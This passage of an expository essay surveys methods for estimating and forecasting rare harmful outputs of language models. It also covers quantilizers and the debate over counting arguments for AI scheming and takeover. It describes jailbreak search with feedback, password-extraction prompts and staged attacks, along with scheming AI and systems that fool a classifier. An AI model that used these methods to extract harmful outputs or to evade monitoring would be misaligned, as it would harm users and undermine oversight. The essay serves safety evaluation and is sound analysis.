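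Even with a good score, the surviving copies can get trapped near one failure region when there are several separate ones. The estimate will then be inaccurate, as Kanjilal and Bect (2026) explain in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*. For a language model, a search might find one style of jailbreak and miss another.

It is also unclear how to score a conversation by its distance from a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues learned such a score from the internal states of Llama Guard, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. They used it to estimate how often a population of users would obtain a forbidden answer if a given fraction of them were attackers.

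The estimated violation rate is the rate of high scores multiplied by a correction factor, because a high score isn't the same as a violation. If one conversation in 1,000 gets a high score, 80% of those are violations, and high scores catch half of all violations, then the true rate is 0.001 × 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 in 1,000. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the real error could be much larger. Measuring the correction factor requires labelled violations from the same population of users, which a developer may not have when violations are very rare.

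### Which method is most accurate?

Later work builds on a comparison by Wu and Hilton, then at the Alignment Research Center. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They generated random input strings from eight sources, such as hexadecimal digits or Spanish text, drawing each token independently. The rare event was the model giving a particular token the highest probability of coming next.

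To find the true rates, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each source through each model. They selected tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so plain sampling would usually have missed a given token.

Their importance sampling altered the distribution of inputs, not answers. One version used gradients to find tokens that made the rare output more likely, then sampled those tokens more often, treating each position separately. Another took a random walk that changed one token at a time, so it could find tokens that work only in combination. Both did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than fitting a bell curve. The bell curve was hardly better than guessing the same constant for every token. The random walk was more accurate for larger models, perhaps because interactions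 between tokens matter more there.

This ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true rate r and an estimate e, the penalty was

r/e − ln(r/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, and importance sampling sometimes returned zero because it found no examples. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because it requires knowing the kind of rates the developer is trying to estimate.

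In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu removed this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their scoring rule penalises an estimate of zero heavily but not infinitely. It also has a setting for how much more to penalise underestimating a rate than overestimating it by the same factor. They added a splitting method that changes the model's activations directly instead of text, so it can move in small steps.

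On the same benchmark, the best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised relative to overestimates. When the penalties were roughly equal, splitting was the most accurate method for the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate as Quadratic Logit Decomposition for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

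Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that errs by overestimating their probability. That seems reasonable if the method reliably overestimates, but nobody has shown that it does outside this benchmark. Their splitting method also has a weakness, because it can reach activations that no actual text would produce.

Even the true rates in this benchmark are uncertain. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives an error of about 48%. The methods' errors are considerably larger, so this uncertainty doesn't explain the differences between them, but it limits how precisely anyone can rank them on the rarest tokens. The benchmark also covers only single tokens, which a developer could filter out. Real harmful outputs are usually long and can be worded in many ways.

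### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may be able to test a thousand queries but expect millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used the worst results of a small test to predict the worst results of a much larger one. Their method relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It has four steps:

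1. For each test query, estimate the probability r that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert r into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln r). The score rises with r and can take any value, so no forecast can give a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to ln(share of queries above ψ) as a function of ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n. This gives a forecast for the worst of n queries.

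A straight line means that −ln r for the worst query falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold. If that factor is 2, the forecast might look like this:

| Queries | −ln r for the worst query | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

One answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would probably reveal nothing, but the trend already points to trouble.

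Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −ln r has a log-normal distribution:

| | Extreme value forecast | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
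| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. The extreme value forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The log-normal forecast is worse because the many harmless queries determine the shape of its curve, while the risk comes from the few most dangerous queries.

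In most of these tests, r was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. This probability can be calculated without sampling, but it leaves out other wordings that would be just as harmful. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would produce harmful information more than half the time.

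Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. That chance can be high even when no single query looks dangerous. If 500,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3%. A rule that blocks only queries with a high individual risk would block none of them.

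Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates. From 7,725 queries (309 requests with 25 rewordings each), they randomly chose 30% as a test set and used it to predict the worst results among the other 70%. For example, if 1% of the test queries have a risk above some threshold, the predicted chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is 63%. The predictions were close to the observed values. However, if the random split was over individual rewordings, as the description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both sets, which made the remaining queries much more like the test queries than future users' queries would be. The remaining set was also only a little over twice the size of the test set, a much shorter extrapolation than those by Jones and colleagues.

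### When forecasts are too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the extreme value forecast on real conversations. They used prompts labelled "toxic" from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The rare behaviour was a reply that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

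They trace such errors to three causes. The ten highest scores vary by chance from one test set to another. The true curve may bend, so a straight line would run too high or too low. And the test may contain no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of query, so the line would describe only the safer kinds.

Their experiment with a secret password shows how easily a test can miss a dangerous kind of query. The model had instructions never to reveal the password, and 0.32% of the prompts contained text optimised to extract it. A test of 44 random prompts would include none of these attacks 87% of the time, and a test of 891 would include none 6% of the time. Fitting the line differently cannot correct for a kind of query missing from the test, unless the risk of ordinary queries happens to be informative about it.

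Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. At first, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5, so the model had become easier to forecast partly by becoming less safe. When they blocked training signals that would raise a prompt's risk, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60 and the worst leaks became far less likely.

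This is promising for small models, but training against a risk score may make the score less informative. The score in the password experiment covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have lowered its score by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling longer replies, and found no leaks in 8,064 replies from a trained model with 4 billion parameters. By the 3/n rule, this excludes leak rates above about one in 2,700 for such prompts.

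Checking a forecast directly takes a test as large as the deployment, so Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by six. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the difficulty of checking as inherent to extrapolation and recommends stating the assumptions clearly.

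All these methods rely on future queries resembling the ones in the test. Importance sampling and splitting can measure a very low rate, but only for a stated model and source of queries. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. Suppose one query in a million is of a new kind that produces a harmful answer 10% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly contain none of these, but a billion queries a day would include about 1,000 of them and produce about 100 harmful answers.

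Developers can reduce this gap by testing on recent queries from real users and updating the forecast during deployment, as Jones and colleagues suggest. This works best when people's habits change slowly, and much less well against people who deliberately search for harmful outputs, because they change their queries when the model refuses them.

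## What efficient search implies for dangerous outputs

If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million times, people who use it for ordinary purposes will hardly ever see that answer. But that rate applies only to people who aren't looking for it. Someone searching for the answer can use each reply to decide what to try next, which may make later trials much more likely to produce it.

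This inference holds only where trials reveal something about the target. Suppose a server has a random 128-bit password that a model has never seen. The model's chance of writing it is one in 2¹²⁸, and if the server only accepts or rejects each guess, no way of prompting the model improves the odds. A harmful answer that safety training has made rare is usually a different case, because the model may still have the knowledge to write it. Angell and colleagues raised the estimated rate for one request from 0.02% to 45% by rewording it, which shows how uneven the effect of safety training can be. Suppression can also be thorough, as when Clay and colleagues suppressed the solution to a mathematics problem and reinforcement learning never recovered it.

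Studies cited in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) show that deliberate search with feedback finds harmful outputs that ordinary use does not. A stronger search can raise an output's probability further, and for some simple kinds of search there is an exact limit on the increase.

### Choosing the best of n answers

If no two answers have the same score, the probability that best-of-n returns a particular answer y is, as Beirami and colleagues show,

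F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the chance that a single answer scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the chance that it scores lower. The difference between F and G is p, the probability of y in a single draw. Factoring the expression gives p times a sum of n terms, none of which exceeds 1, so the result is at most np.

This limit also follows more simply, because best-of-n can only return an answer it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given answer at least once in n attempts is at most np. The limit therefore holds for any scoring rule, including one an attacker designed. It also holds for all harmful answers taken together, if p is their total probability.

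For an answer with p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1,000, the highest possible probability is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under one in a thousand. The answer reaches this probability only if it has the highest score of all. With a lower score, it may become less likely than it was in a single draw:

| Share of single draws that score lower | Effect of best-of-1,000 on the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| Almost all | about 1,000 times higher |
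| 99.9% | 368 times higher |
| 99% | 23 times lower |
| 50% | effectively zero |

An answer becomes more likely only if it scores in roughly the top 0.7%. A scoring rule that reliably puts harmful answers in the lower 99% therefore makes the model safer, but if it gives a few of them very high scores, those few become much more common.

The limit of n applies to a single choice among complete answers. A search that chooses in stages can do far more with the same number of draws. On a ten-dial lock, 100 random combinations have at most a 100 in ten billion chance of including the right one. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, a searcher can instead draw ten random digits per dial and keep the one that clicks. This also takes 100 draws, but it opens the lock 1.4% of the time, which is about 1.4 million times as often, because the gains at each stage multiply. A developer who relies on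 the limit of n has to be sure that nobody gets feedback on partial results.

### The cost in bits of making a rare output likely

Bits can also measure how far a search or further training has moved a model from its original behaviour. This measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the outputs of the changed model.

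Suppose we change a model so that it always hits a target it originally hit with probability p, while keeping the relative probabilities of outputs within the target the same. Each of those outputs becomes 1/p times as likely, so the changed model's divergence from the original is log₂(1/p) bits. This is the smallest divergence possible for a model that always hits the target. For a target with an original probability of one in a million, it is about 20 bits.

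Best-of-n produces a shift of at most

log₂ n − 1.44 × (n − 1)/n

bits, which is about 8.5 for n = 1,000. Several earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of them preferred. However large n is, the shift never exceeds one bit, because always giving the preferred output costs only that much. In general, the shift levels off at log₂(1/p), where p is the original probability of the highest-scoring output.

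Making an output with p = 10⁻⁶ likely takes a shift of about 20 bits, less than the 24 bits that three letters take up in an ordinary text file. Best-of-n has to repeat its search for every answer, and each search needs about 693,000 draws for an even chance of finding such an output. Further training can build the shift into the model's weights, after which each answer takes a single draw.

When developers penalise a model's divergence from the original during reinforcement learning, with β as the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

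new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a faulty reward gives a harmful output one point more than every other output. If the output starts with a probability of one in a million and the penalty β is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and it appears 2% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to e²⁰, and the output appears 99.8% of the time. Real training may never reach these probabilities, because it first has to sample the output or receive examples of it. Under the formula, an output with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

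A small divergence is reassuring about a model's common behaviour, and Beirami and colleagues value it as a sign that the model has kept its original abilities. It is much less reassuring about rare outputs, because the divergence is an average. For an output that starts at one in a million, the smallest shifts that could produce each new probability are:

| New probability | Smallest possible shift |
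|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.009 bits |
| 1% | 0.12 bits |
| 10% | 1.5 bits |
| 50% | 9 bits |
| Almost 100% | 20 bits |

A developer who measures a divergence of 0.12 bits therefore can't rule out that some harmful output has become 10,000 times more common. The limit on best-of-n gives better protection because it applies to each output separately.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a search around a limit of this kind. Taylor's 2016 paper proposes *quantilizers*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions people have reason to trust, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction q.

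The top fraction of actions has a total probability of q in the trusted distribution. Choosing only from that fraction multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q and reduces all the others to zero, so the expected harm can rise by at most a factor of 1/q. If one trusted action in ten million is disastrous, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% causes a disaster at most once in 100,000 decisions on average. This is true even if the goal is so badly specified that every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%.

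Taylor also showed that quantilizers are the best strategy with this guarantee. Someone who doesn't know which actions are harmful can keep the guarantee only by capping how much more likely each action becomes. Under such a cap, the best strategy gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows. Best-of-100 has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1%, but uses it less fully. On average, its choice outranks 99.0% of the trusted actions, while the quantilizer's outranks 99.5%.

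The guarantee covers one decision at a time. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, will cause a disaster every hundred days on average. MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on the choice of trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm. It adds that lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, so an operator may keep lowering it until the system suddenly fails.

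Another objection is that a quantilizer might build a second system with no such limit. MIRI answers that this is unlikely if handing over decisions in this way would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. That conditional claim is correct, since the cap applies to building a successor as it does to any other action. But programmers build powerful optimisers quite often, so doing so might not be bizarre under a distribution based on their behaviour. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself.

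A more basic limitation is that the cap applies to useful actions too. Suppose only one trusted plan in a billion would achieve some very ambitious goal, while one in ten million would be disastrous. To succeed reliably, the quantilizer has to pick from the top billionth. The upper limit on the risk of disaster is then a billion times one in ten million, or 100, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. Quantilizers therefore offer protection on tasks that people already do fairly often, but on tasks that almost no human plan would achieve, safety depends on how many of the successful plans are disastrous.

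### Are most successful plans dangerous?

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay by Rob Bensinger, argues that successful plans for sufficiently ambitious goals are nearly all dangerous. Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely. All we know about it is that carrying it out would achieve some superhuman technological goal, such as a fast computer simulation of a human brain. Bensinger expects that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

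- Reaching such a goal usually takes knowledge and technology that are powerful enough to do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes possible threats, whatever the goal is.
- People could get in the way, and their bodies, food, water and air are resources.

On this view, the danger lies in the plan itself, so a system could be dangerous without malice or self-awareness. Bensinger thinks current machine learning is on track to produce systems whose plans resemble random successful plans more than they resemble the plans of brilliant people. Bensinger adds that training on human text doesn't remove the problem, because a system can predict people without being like them, just as a weather model doesn't have to resemble a cloud.

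The argument depends heavily on the distribution that the search starts from. Let D be the probability that this distribution gives to dangerous plans that work, and S the probability it gives to safe plans that work. If the search keeps the first plan that works and ignores safety, the chance of a dangerous result is

D / (D + S)

The number of plans tried doesn't appear in this expression. If D is 10⁻¹² and S is 10⁻¹⁵, the result is dangerous 99.9% of the time. If the values are swapped, it is dangerous 0.1% of the time. Both searches need about a trillion trials, so the difficulty of a search doesn't by itself determine how likely the result is to be dangerous.

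Greater search strength does matter when plans receive a score instead of a pass or fail, because a stronger search then returns higher-scoring plans. If seizing more resources makes success a little more certain, the highest-scoring plans may be more dangerous than those that merely work. This part of Bensinger's argument seems stronger than the appeal to random plans, because it concerns what makes plans succeed. It still doesn't show that the danger is always extreme. The Moon landings were very ambitious and took enormous resources, yet the plan killed few people. Bensinger would reply that people made that plan, and that AI systems needn't share the values and ways of thinking that people have in common.

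### The dispute over counting arguments

A *counting argument* is an inference that an outcome is likely because most of the possibilities lead to it. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against one about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. The argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had described in a report on scheming, is that very many goals could lead an AI to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well without scheming, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

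Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to new questions, but networks trained this way do learn to generalise.

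Networks that fail to generalise also exist close to the ones that training finds. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their examples almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new cases. Ordinary training in the same setting avoided these solutions and reached 98.5% accuracy on new cases, because it favours some kinds of solution over others. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer how likely training is to produce a schemer from the number of possible schemers, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

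In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges extends the criticism to MIRI's wider case for AI doom, comparing that case to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could reach one by modifying the other, however improbable it would be to find either from scratch. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human data and move in fairly small steps. Gyges accepts that this could go badly wrong if researchers misjudge the size of a step or how well they understand their existing systems.

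#### Answers to the criticism

One answer is that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights, which training adjusts, instead of functions. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting them predicts that networks will generalise. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because a simple specification leaves many bits free to take any value. Correct counting could then predict both that networks generalise and that their goals differ from those their developers intended.

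Byrnes adds that good results in training don't narrow down the goals of a capable schemer, because it would give the right answers whatever it wanted. This differs from addition, where a wrong function eventually gives wrong answers. But the argument applies only if the system can already scheme, and Byrnes doubts that this is a good way to think about current language models.

A small experiment cited in the same discussion gives some support to each side. In a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, a program learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in a few per cent of the training games, the program learned to collect it. A little more variety in the data was enough to correct the goal because the researchers knew which difference to test.

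*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a paradox of Joseph Bertrand's to show why such disputes are hard to settle. The paradox concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that fits exactly inside the circle. The chance is 1/3 if "random" means joining two random points on the circle, 1/2 if it means choosing the chord's midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if it means choosing the midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the chord, and the same is true of a "random" goal or plan until someone specifies how to choose it.

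A reader replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any sampling method not designed to favour them. The essay's author answered with an example from biology. Hardly any of the possible genomes for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs again and again. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that produces friendly systems as reliably. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, though weaker evidence the further the method of counting is from how developers actually train AI systems.

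Belrose and Pope seem right that the number of dangerous possibilities can't support a confident forecast. But showing that training has biases doesn't show that they favour safety. Belrose and Pope do give reasons to think they do. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply at the right moment. Their figure of 0.1% depends on those reasons as well as on the failure of the counting argument.

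Belrose and Pope also consider very strong search. They imagine a hospital system that samples N surgical plans from a language model and chooses the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit, according to a classifier trained on past cases. With a huge N, they expect the system to choose a plan that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery. This is a good reason to doubt that strong search always produces cunning plans, although patients who need surgery would still suffer. It is a weaker reply to Bensinger, whose argument concerns plans that really work.

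The starting distribution also explains why some writers worry less about systems that imitate people. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that such systems pose little risk of human extinction, unlike agents trained to plan far ahead as competently as possible. Current language models get both kinds of training, first on human text and then with rewards. Starting from human text gives less assurance of safety as reward training shifts the output distribution by more bits.

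### Defenders and attackers

A developer can search for harmful outputs before an attacker does, and can use the model's weights and internal activations, which outsiders often can't see. The developer can then retrain the model or block similar requests. If the fix generalises, one discovery prevents many harmful outputs, but an attacker needs only one that the developer missed.

Suppose both sides search at random in the same way, and the defender fixes every flaw found before the attacker starts. If the defender makes k trials for each of the attacker's, the chance that the defender misses a particular flaw and the attacker finds it is at most

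(k / (k + 1))ᵏ / (k + 1)

whatever the flaw's hit rate is. The defender finds common flaws, and neither side finds extremely rare ones. The most dangerous flaws lie in between, with a hit rate of roughly one in the number of trials the defender made. If a system has 100 independent flaws, all with this most dangerous hit rate, the chances are:

| Defender's trials per attacker's trial | One particular flaw | At least one of 100 flaws |
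|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.37% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.037% | 3.6% |

Searching first is therefore an advantage, but a defender who faces many flaws needs a very large lead. A real system would usually do better than the table shows, because its flaws would not all have the worst possible hit rate.

This calculation assumes, in the defender's favour, that attackers search the same way as the defender and that flaws are fixed once found. An attacker who searches differently may easily find flaws that the defender's search almost never reaches, and thousands of reported software flaws remain unfixed. Bensinger argues more generally that in the history of computer security, robust software has almost always lagged far behind software that isn't robust. The essay gives no figures for this, but slow repairs are consistent with it.

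Defenders can also make each attempt risky for the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success and a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the account blocked. The attacker then has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding before losing the account. Rarity protects well here even against a deliberate search, because blocking ends the search early. The protection weakens if accounts are easy to replace, since an attacker with 1,000 accounts would have a 63% chance of success. It also weakens if the attacker learns from each reply and so needs fewer attempts.

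Monitoring of this kind works only while the model runs on the developer's computers. Once people can download the weights, they can run any number of trials unobserved and train the model further. The developer can release a corrected version but can't recall the old one, so it has to search for flaws before the release.
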